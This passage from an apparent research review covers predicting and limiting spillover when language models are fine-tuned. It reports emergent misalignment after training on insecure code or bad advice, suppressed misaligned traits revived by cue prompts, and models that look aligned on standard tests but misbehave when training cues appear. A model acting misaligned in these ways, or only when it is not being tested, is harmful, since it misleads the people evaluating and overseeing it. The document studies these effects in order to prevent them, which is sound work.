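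Qin and colleagues describe all these failures as cases of low similarity, but negation fails because the similarity is high. GradSim predicts whether an answer will change with the edit, and that change can be wrong.

The linear memory used earlier for facts shows what the measure combines. In that memory, the gradient of an answer's score is the answer's vector multiplied by the subject's key, so the cosine of two gradients is

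$$\cos(u_1, u_2)\,\cos(k_1, k_2)$$

The first factor is how similar the answers are, and the second is key overlap. Both are high for the negated sentence because it has the same answer as the plain sentence and almost the same key.

### Cheaper measurements and later tests

A gradient has one entry for every weight, so for Llama 3 8B it takes 32 gigabytes to store per fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares representations, which take about 16 kilobytes per fact. The method runs each fact's prompt through the model as far as the last of the layers thought to store facts (the ninth layer in Llama 3 8B), takes the representation at the end of the subject's name, and calculates the cosine between the representations of different facts.

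They then made edits with five methods in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, and measured how much the model's output changed on other facts. The rank correlation between similarity and the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92 for their measure and 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. These figures may be optimistic because they chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of changes, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with random pairs. For Llama 3, their comparison of layers also gives lower correlations (0.62 to 0.71) than their main results (0.80 to 0.88).

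The measure also ignores direction, so a fact that the model became surer of counts the same as one it lost. This may be why GradSim had some success here with facts that nobody meant to change, although Qin and colleagues had found none. They had counted rises and falls separately, and these can cancel out.

Baser and colleagues used their measure to map 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects. A test that checks only facts about the edited entity would miss most of those links.

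Another approach predicts forgetting from records of what a model forgot after earlier training. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) fixes a model's errors one at a time, records which earlier examples the model then gets wrong, and trains a second model to predict this forgetting. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) arranges measurements of forgetting in a table with a row for each training task and a column for each old example. If a few patterns explain most of the table, a developer can estimate a new row, which may cover 100,000 examples, from a handful of measured entries. This saves a lot of testing, but the developer has to train on the new task first to get those entries.

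*Follow the Gradient* (2026) extends gradient comparison from facts to behavior. It tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful answers that models give after training on that code. Because the test uses answers from models that have already been trained, it traces harmful behavior back to the training data rather than predicting it.

### A lower limit on spillover

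These methods estimate which facts will change. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead examines when some change elsewhere is unavoidable.

For a model that outputs a single number, let *g*ₓ be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights at input *x*. Gradient descent on a few examples changes the weights by a linear combination of those examples' gradients, at least at first. These combinations form the fine-tuning tangent space, *T*. With 30 examples, *T* has at most 30 dimensions, even if the model has billions of weights.

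The population kernel describes how other inputs respond:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[g_x g_x^{\top}\right]$$

The average runs over whatever inputs the developer wants to protect. If the weights move by a small vector *v*, then *v*ᵀ*Kv* is approximately the mean squared change in the output on those inputs. The tangent-space overlap, *γ*, comes from the direction in *T* that disturbs them least:

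$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T,\ v \neq 0} \frac{v^{\top} K v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If *γ* is above zero, every direction available to fine-tuning disturbs the protected inputs at least a little. The theorem turns this into a minimum amount of spillover:

$$\text{mean squared change elsewhere} \ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^{2}$$

Here *r* lists the gaps between the old outputs and the new targets, *σ* is the most that a weight movement of length 1 can change the outputs on the training examples, and *c* is a constant. To close the gaps, the weights must move at least ‖*r*‖/*σ*, and any such movement within *T* causes a squared change of at least *γ*² times its squared length. Most of the proof shows that this still holds approximately when the gradients shift a little during training.

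For example, a model might have two weights and output their inner product with the input, so that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. The developer wants to raise the output at (1, 0) by 1 without changing the output at (0.6, 0.8).

| Change to the weights | Length of the change | Effect at (1, 0) | Effect at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), chosen by gradient descent | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
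| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The tangent space is the line through (1, 0), and *γ* is 0.6. The theorem gives a minimum squared change of 0.36, which equals the actual squared change. With one training example and one protected input, *γ* is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients, multiplied by the length of the protected input's gradient. Tangent-space overlap therefore extends GradSim to whole sets of examples.

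The table also shows why keeping the weight changes small does not prevent spillover. As in the earlier calculation for medical advice, the change that avoids spillover is larger, here by 25 per cent, so a penalty on weight movement favours the change that spills over. A penalty strong enough to halve the movement limits the change in the protected output to 0.3, but it also leaves the edit half made. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that penalising weight movement in a language model left forgetting at around 10 points, and that a stronger penalty reduced it only by making the new facts harder to learn.

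Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models, two-layer networks and a network with a single attention layer. They pretrained each on two groups of inputs, changed the targets of 8 to 100 examples from one group, and measured the effect on the other. Each group lay close to a six-dimensional space, and the two spaces shared from none to all of their directions. With 32 changed examples, the mean squared change in the attention network's output rose from 0.006 when the groups shared no directions to 0.149 when they shared all of them. Penalizing weight movement made the weights move considerably less, but spillover remained large when the groups shared many directions.

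The theorem's setting differs from fine-tuning a chatbot. The theorem assumes squared loss, while language models train on the logarithm of a probability. It also assumes that fine-tuning uses few examples and barely changes the weights. Awasthi and colleagues say that language models need a more detailed study.

The guarantee also weakens as examples are added, because a larger tangent space is more likely to contain a harmless direction. Suppose the developer also wants to raise the output at (0, 1) by 1. The tangent space is now the whole plane, which includes the direction (0.8, −0.6). Moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the protected output at (0.6, 0.8), so the overlap drops to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet gradient descent would change the weights by (1, 1) and the protected output by 1.4, more than twice as much as before.

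### Which questions will get harmful answers

The most direct test of whether emergent misalignment can be predicted comes from Zhang and colleagues' June 2026 study, which varied the learning-rate schedule. They asked whether a model's representation of a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicts how harmful its answer will be afterwards.

The researchers tested two Qwen models with 32 billion weights each on 320 questions from a harmfulness test and 1,414 that resembled ordinary user requests. They took each question's representation from the last layer and measured its squared component along 150 random directions. They then fitted a lasso, a linear formula that drops unhelpful terms, to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from these measurements, and checked it on questions left out of the fitting.

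| Training data and test questions | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, ordinary requests | 39–44% |
| Risky financial advice, harmfulness test | 46–52% |
| Insecure code, harmfulness test | 22–38% |

The formula's typical error was 16 to 21 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for guessing the average every time. Shuffling the scores among the questions eliminated the formula's predictive power, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

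Representations from the pretrained model, which had no safety training, worked about as well as those from the model that the researchers fine-tuned. The formula may therefore partly detect questions that tend to get harmful answers from any model. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on different data misbehaved on somewhat different questions.

A bigger limitation is that the formula must be fitted to scores from a model that has already had the bad training. It can predict results for untested questions, but before training on a new dataset, a developer has no scores to fit it to. The distance measure that Li and colleagues used doesn't need these scores.

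Watching the model's representations during training may not give much warning either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the representations drifted back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

### Forecasting what the change will be

A developer may also want to know what sort of change to expect. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effect of training without doing it. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged the representations of their final tokens at each layer. They then added this average to the model's representations while it answered test questions:

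$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$$

where *a* is the ordinary representation and *α* sets the strength. The idea resembles the traces that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning, except that here the average comes from the data before any training.

The training sets made models favour something, such as pandas, even though people and language models had screened the examples to remove any open reference to it. The table shows how often, in per cent, Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

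| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecast got the direction right for three of the four, badly underestimated Reagan, and missed the collapse in answers naming New York. The reported accuracy is inflated because the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. The model writes nonsense when the strength is too high, so a developer would need another way to choose it. The method would also predict a change in answers about pandas only if someone suspected one and asked the model about animals.

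Training on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8 to 45.4 per cent, close to the forecast of 44.9. Training on secure code raised it more, to 47.9 per cent, against a forecast of 45.1. The method predicted almost the same small rise for both datasets, so it did not identify the worse one.

If a language model reads the data, researchers don't have to guess the trait in advance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a model the full dataset and asks it to list specific, testable changes that training on the data would cause, even on unrelated prompts, starting with the most likely. This should work best when the data contains visible clues, such as outdated bird names. GPT-4o detected none of the four preferences when Wang and colleagues had it judge their screened datasets.

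### Which kind of similarity matters

Some of these results seem to contradict each other. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented places, it forgot more when the new names were closer to those of real cities. But in the FACTPROP experiments, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between how similar two entities' names were and whether a fact about one flipped after an update to the other. And in one of Awasthi and colleagues' experiments, spillover was greater when the protected inputs were further from the training examples.

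The three studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's representations of the names, the FACTPROP study compared their spelling, and Awasthi and colleagues measured the distance between raw inputs. "Milan" and "Mulan" differ by one letter, but a model probably represents them differently because one is a city and the other is a Chinese heroine.

Raw distance can mislead even in the two-weight model. The input (3, 4) is five times as far from (1, 0) as (0.6, 0.8) is, but the same edit changes the output by 3 for (3, 4) and by only 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8). The two inputs point in the same direction, but (3, 4) is five times as long, so its gradient is too.

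The most realistic of Kaplan and colleagues' invented names contained pieces of real ones, so their experiment can't fully separate spelling from representation. In FACTPROP's pairs of real entities, spelling is a poor guide to how a model represents them, except when names are nearly identical. Sixty-four per cent of facts flipped where spelling similarity was at least 0.8 out of 1, compared with 35 per cent where it was below 0.2. Nearly identical names often share tokens, so their keys probably overlap too, but they made up under 1 per cent of the pairs.

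This explanation would be easy to test by measuring key overlap for the FACTPROP pairs. If overlap also failed to predict the flips, the training most likely damaged the model too generally for any kind of similarity to matter.

### Where damage falls and what it looks like

The table compares these methods with others from earlier sections.

| Predictor | What it needs | What it forecasts | Evidence |
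|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | A gradient for each fact and answer | Whether a given answer will rise with the edit | Correlations up to 0.85 for wanted changes, none for facts that should stay the same |
| Similarity at one layer | Part of one run through the model per fact | How much a fact will change, in either direction | Rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 in three older models |
| Key overlap | Representations of new and old subjects | Which new names will cause more forgetting | Correct order for four sets of names in a controlled experiment |
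| Tangent-space overlap | Gradients for the training examples and a sample of other inputs | The least total change to expect | A proof, and tests on very small networks |
| Question representations | Scores from a model that has had the training | Which other questions will get harmful answers | 22 to 52 per cent of the variation in two Qwen models |
| Average training representation | The data and a list of traits to test for | Whether a trait will become more common | Right direction for three of four preferences in one model |
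| Keyword probability | The training text | How far a surprising word will spread | A consistent relation across 1,320 texts and several models |
| Popularity | A large network of facts | Which facts will flip most often | Higher flip rates in four models, perhaps partly due to the type of question |

Most of these methods predict where damage will occur or how large it will be. For example, similarity of representations can show that an edit to Milan puts Turin at risk, but the developer has to look at the training data to see that the model may then place Turin in Switzerland.

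Spillover in facts is usually easy to predict, since the wrong answer is often one the model has just learned. Changes in behavior are harder to predict because they can appear in answers about things the training data never mentioned, as with the outdated bird names. A developer could use representations to find the prompts most likely to change, then have a language model read the training data and suggest what to look for in the answers. Gradient similarity could in principle cover both steps, but only for answers someone has already thought to check.

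## Limiting spillover in alignment training

A developer who expects training on Milan to damage what a model knows about Turin can penalise changes in the model's answers, restrict which weights change, or alter the training text and the prompts around it. Researchers have tested most of these methods on either facts or behaviour, but seldom on both. The choice is harder in alignment training because it teaches a model broad values, such as honesty, from a limited number of examples, so some lessons have to generalise beyond those examples.

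### Holding the answers in place

For forgotten facts, the best remedy that Kaplan and colleagues tested was self-distillation, which keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained it on known and new facts together, using the loss

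$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a KL penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength.

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 under ordinary training, and the model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts, compared with 95 per cent. In two larger models, the method prevented about 80 per cent of the loss on well-known facts and 90 per cent of the larger loss on partly known ones. It did not reduce the loss on facts that the small model barely knew.

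The penalty looks only at the training examples, so it isn't obvious why it should protect Turin. A short calculation suggests one reason. If *λ* is 1, the loss for a single new fact is lowest when

$$p_{\text{model}}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathbf{1}(y = \text{new answer}) + p_{\text{copy}}(y)\right]$$

where the first term in the brackets is 1 for the new answer and 0 for any other. If the copy gave the new answer a probability of 1 per cent, training stops at 50.5 per cent. The new answer already ranks first, and the logarithm of its odds has risen by 4.6. Ordinary training keeps going, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes a rise of 11.5, which means about 2.5 times as large a push on every city with a similar key. (Kaplan and colleagues also sharpened both sets of probabilities before comparing them. That moves the stopping point, but the new answer still gets at least half the probability.)

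The other answers also keep their odds relative to one another, which seems to matter. When the penalty covered only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, forgetting was about 3 points. When it covered 76 random tokens, forgetting was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

Penalties on the weights did much worse. The table gives each method's result at its best setting, in per cent.

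| Method | Old facts recalled | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from the copy's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC, which protects the weights that matter most for known facts | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

A stronger EWC penalty raised recall of old facts to 87 per cent but cut learning of new ones to 44 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to EWC because the method needs data from the original training to identify the important weights, and Kaplan and colleagues had to use a sample of known facts instead. Still, the earlier example with two weights gave reason to expect weight penalties to do badly.

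A KL penalty can also act on prompts outside the training data. In the study that found very high flip rates after a single false fact, Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the model's answers stable on a small set of "anchor" questions not linked, even indirectly, to the updated fact. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average flip rate was 79.8 per cent without anchors, 74.7 with random anchors, 71.6 with rare facts and 68.0 with popular facts, and even five popular anchors helped.

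After training on 100 false facts from MQuAKE, popular anchors lowered the same model's flip rate from 89.7 to 41.4 per cent. In Gemma 4 31B, they lowered it from 9.3 to 6.2 per cent, while random anchors raised it to 35.1 per cent. There is no obvious reason for a penalty on changing answers to nearly quadruple the flip rate, so small differences between kinds of anchor may be noise. In the single-fact experiment, the best anchors still left two-thirds of the tested facts wrong, and gentler training would probably have helped more.

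### Limiting which weights change

A simpler option for a developer who wants to teach a format or a tone, but no new facts, is to train only the model's attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this with the small model, it answered 95 per cent of the known training questions correctly and kept 93 per cent of the old facts, but learned only 1 per cent of the new ones. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so they had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

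When other parts of the small model were trained instead, it also lost more old facts as it learned more new ones. Training one portion of the feed-forward layers, for example, led the model to learn 24 per cent of the new facts and keep 88 per cent of the old. Freezing weights therefore seems to protect old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, and it offers no way to add a fact about Milan's new tram line without losing others.

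Sun and colleagues studied priming, in which words from a newly learned text, such as "vermilion", turn up in unrelated answers. They found that they could reduce it by discarding the largest weight changes from training. They first tested whether a few large changes were responsible for most of the learning. Keeping only the largest 15 per cent preserved both the memory of the text and the priming, while keeping only the next largest 15 per cent reduced the priming. They then discarded the largest 8 per cent and kept the rest, the reverse of the usual practice. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. The method also worked in Gemma and Llama, but discarding 4 per cent did little.

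Sun and colleagues do not know why discarding the largest changes works. Perhaps those changes affect many prompts at once, like the common shift that Palit and colleagues removed from a model trained on new facts. But removing that shift also made the model forget some of the new facts, while discarding the largest changes apparently did not. Sun and colleagues tested their method on one odd text at a time, so it may fail for thousands of facts at once.

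### Rewriting and diluting the training text

Sun and colleagues also reduced priming by changing the text. Their "stepping-stone" method takes a sentence with a very improbable keyword and adds descriptions before the keyword to make it much less surprising. For example, "Joy is most often associated with the color vermilion" might become a sentence that describes a warm color, a bright red that painters once made from cinnabar, before naming vermilion.

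The method was tested on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword. Median priming fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. In PaLM 2, rewording the text and spelling out its logical consequences both reduced priming less. The method requires some extra writing, which a language model can do, but someone first has to find the surprising words.

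Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into their synthetic documents and tagged the synthetic ones. The model then mentioned the new subject much less often in unrelated contexts. They included the tag in the model's input but did not train the model to produce it. Because the web pages had no tag, the model could learn to associate the new subject with tagged text. The extra pages double the number of training documents.

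### Asking for the unwanted trait

The tag marks a context without describing it, whereas inoculation prompting explicitly requests the unwanted trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the test left the instruction out, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

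The same method also limits the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. During training, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" came before the examples. When tested without that prompt, the models were much less misaligned than models fine-tuned without it, though they still showed the narrow behavior in the training data, such as writing insecure code.

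Tan and colleagues think an inoculation prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This resembles the stepping-stone method, except that the explanation is in the prompt. In one test, they taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

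The prompt's meaning matters more than its presence. Neither a meaningless tag nor a coding prompt that did not mention errors prevented misalignment. If key overlap fully explained emergent misalignment, the tag should have helped at least a little, because test prompts lack it and are therefore less like the training prompts. This favors the idea that the model draws on what an answer implies about its author.

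Similarity to the inoculation prompt still affects when the suppressed trait returns. Tan and colleagues elicited broad misalignment from inoculated models with various system prompts, including "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal representation of it is closer to that of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts.

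Newer versions of inoculation prompting try to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to training examples that contain the trait. Clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and instructions to do the opposite. In the main tests of *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), models trained this way still gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 per cent of the time when a user typed the description of the trait. Replacing the description with a trained token cut this to at most 8 per cent. But in the OLMo model, the token also suppressed part of a trait that the researchers wanted to keep.

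### Penalties and mixed data compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared remedies for misconduct under the same conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with about 5,400 examples of each. Besides a KL penalty and inoculation, they tested preventive steering, which adds an "evil" persona vector to the model's representations during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce that trait.

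They also mixed in ordinary requests with good answers, amounting to 5 per cent of the training data. In the best version, they chose the answers that aligned models found much more predictable than misaligned ones did, using the score

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where each *L* is a model's average loss on the answer and *ε* is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the model incoherent, so they removed those. The misaligned models had trained on different subjects from the one under test.

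A good remedy should lower misalignment elsewhere without preventing the model from learning its task, even when the task is to give bad advice. The researchers therefore also tested the remedies on harmless tasks, including arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped and reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The first three columns below average the published results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four bad datasets or the three swapped versions of the arithmetic. The last column is for a smaller Qwen model, which scored 66 per cent before training.

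| Remedy | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Bad answers in the trained subject | Swapped arithmetic correct | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 88% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35% | 38–66% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 36% | 91% |
| Random good answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 34% | 91% |
| Selected good answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% | not tested |

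The KL penalty nearly eliminated misalignment but stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all, though the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training examples themselves, where it conflicted with the new arithmetic because the original model treats a plus sign as addition. Soligo and colleagues avoided this conflict by penalising changes on other subjects instead, but according to Kaczér and colleagues, the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

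Mixing in selected good answers worked best overall, which seems to contradict Soligo and colleagues, who could not confine the effects of training on bad medical advice by mixing in good advice on other subjects. But the mixtures were different, and most scores in the table come from single runs. Mixing in good data may also hide some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that both this method and inoculation can leave a model behaving well on standard questions but badly when a prompt contains cues from its training.

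Inoculation looks weak here, though it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model. It may be weak because the prompt doesn't always bring out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models often ignored such prompts before fine-tuning, perhaps because they refuse harmful requests, and that telling the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular tastes. Adding the model's reports about itself to the training data worked better than inoculation or adding ordinary good answers. The largest set of self-reports increased the number of training examples by 50 per cent.

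The simplest remedy is to train less. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. A lower learning rate, which is an option when developers can't inspect a model partway through training, removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance. Another group searched for a learning-rate schedule with both a better fit and much less harm and found none. The two results are compatible because stopping early gives up some of the fit.

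### When a lesson is supposed to spread

Developers cannot write a training example for every situation in which a model might deceive someone, so alignment training works only if its effects spill over to other situations. For example, training a model to be honest about medical results needs to make it more honest about its own mistakes too. Methods that limit unwanted spillover may also limit this useful kind.

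A KL penalty can't tell the two kinds apart. For small changes in the scores *s* of the possible answers, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\Delta s\right]$$

with the variance taken over the reference model's probabilities. Reversing every change leaves the variance the same. On a request outside the training data, the penalty therefore resists a step towards honesty as strongly as an equal step towards deceit.

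Good conduct learned in narrow training spreads to other cases. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on answers that followed a written set of principles. The fine-tuning data left out whole categories of harmful request, and the model became safer on those categories as well.

How widely alignment training changes a model's behavior depends on the training material. When Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its safety tests, misconduct fell on that test but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved conduct, even though this material looked very unlike the tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models first trained on documents discussing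 different specifications of good conduct could end up with different values after identical alignment training.

Pretraining a model on examples of good AI conduct doesn't necessarily protect it from the effects of later harmful fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had seen many more of these examples behaved better at first, but after fine-tuning on bad financial, medical or sports advice, they became misaligned like the others.

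None of these experiments combined good training data with a remedy for confining its effects. The closest evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues' Alpaca test, which used instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They measured the small model's recall of 229 well-known facts and how often a judge preferred its answers to reference answers on 200 instructions.

| Training | Answers preferred | Facts recalled at the end |
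|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation preserved the model's factual knowledge while still letting it get better at following instructions. The 1.8-point difference from ordinary training means little, because the untrained model's score varied by 2 points between evaluations. Training only the attention layers may have reduced quality somewhat. The test covered only one small model and measured its helpfulness, not its honesty or restraint.

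The choice of reference copy may explain why self-distillation did no harm. A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, and Kaplan and colleagues take their copy after the first pass of training, when the model has presumably begun to follow instructions. In their experiment with separate facts, a copy taken before any training slowed learning and gave the worst recall of old facts. A developer could train values in the same order, first teaching the broad lesson without a penalty, then freezing a copy and adding narrow material with the penalty on. The developer could also apply the penalty only to questions whose answers should not change, such as factual questions about Turin, so that the model's conduct can still change.

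Remedies that target a named trait, such as inoculation and preventive steering, should interfere less with good behavior, but they can suppress more than intended. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to use capitals. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the model trains on the prompts as well as the answers. These remedies also require the developer to know the unwanted trait in advance.

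Researchers could fairly easily run the missing experiment by repeating the training on principled answers with each remedy in turn and measuring safety on the categories left out of training. If a remedy reduced the safety improvement on those categories as much as it reduces emergent misalignment, it would be unsuitable for alignment training, however well it protects the model's factual knowledge.

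### A check before and after training

Whatever remedy a trainer uses, the same set of questions before and after training can show what else changed. For an update that moves Milan to Switzerland, it could look like this:

| Group | Example questions | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Near facts | Milan's population, Turin's country | Same subject, or high key overlap |
| Distant facts | Osaka's country, Lima's country | Same kind of question, low key overlap |
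| Unrelated facts | Who wrote a novel, when a metal melts | Different subject and different kind of question |
| Conduct | Requests for advice, questions about the model's mistakes | Several kinds of misconduct, each with its own score |

The trainer should score facts that ought to change, such as Milan's currency, separately from facts that ought to stay the same. For the second group, the trainer should record the margin as well as whether the answer is right.

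The check also needs a control, since any fine-tuning may do some damage. The trainer can give a second copy of the model the same number of examples in the same format, but with harmless content, and calculate

$$\text{spillover} = \text{flip rate after the update} - \text{flip rate after the control}$$

If the update flips 22 per cent of facts related to Milan and 5 per cent of unrelated facts, and the control flips 4 per cent of each, the spillover is 18 percentage points for related facts and 1 point for unrelated ones. If the control also flips 20 per cent of each, the training procedure is too harsh, and a lower learning rate is the first thing to try.

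Training on "Milan is in Italy" is an obvious control, but it barely changes the weights because the model already knows the fact. A fact about a random identifier, such as the country of "Loc_fcfb46ee", would be a useful second control, because the model has to learn it and the identifier's key overlaps less with those of real cities. For training on behavior, the best control is training on good answers to the same prompts.

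Small samples limit what the check can detect. With 300 facts in a group and a flip rate of about 5 per cent, the difference in flip rate between update and control has a standard error of roughly 1.8 percentage points, so a spillover of 2 points could easily be chance. If none of 300 answers shows misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

Adding questions won't help if they don't elicit the misconduct. Li and colleagues found more harmful answers on prompts closer to the training data, so some conduct questions should imitate the training format and some should repeat any inoculation prompt. Even these may miss a model that misbehaves only in response to a cue nobody thought to include. The separate scores also matter, because Domingues and colleagues found models with the same overall rate of misalignment but different kinds of misconduct.

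Passing the check also doesn't show how the model will behave after later training. A fact that survives this update may have lost most of its margin over wrong answers, and a suppressed trait may return when another team fine-tunes the model. If the trainer keeps adjusting the remedy until the model passes, the score may improve without better conduct elsewhere, as happened when Anthropic trained on dilemmas that resembled its own test. Some of the questions should therefore stay unused until training is finished.
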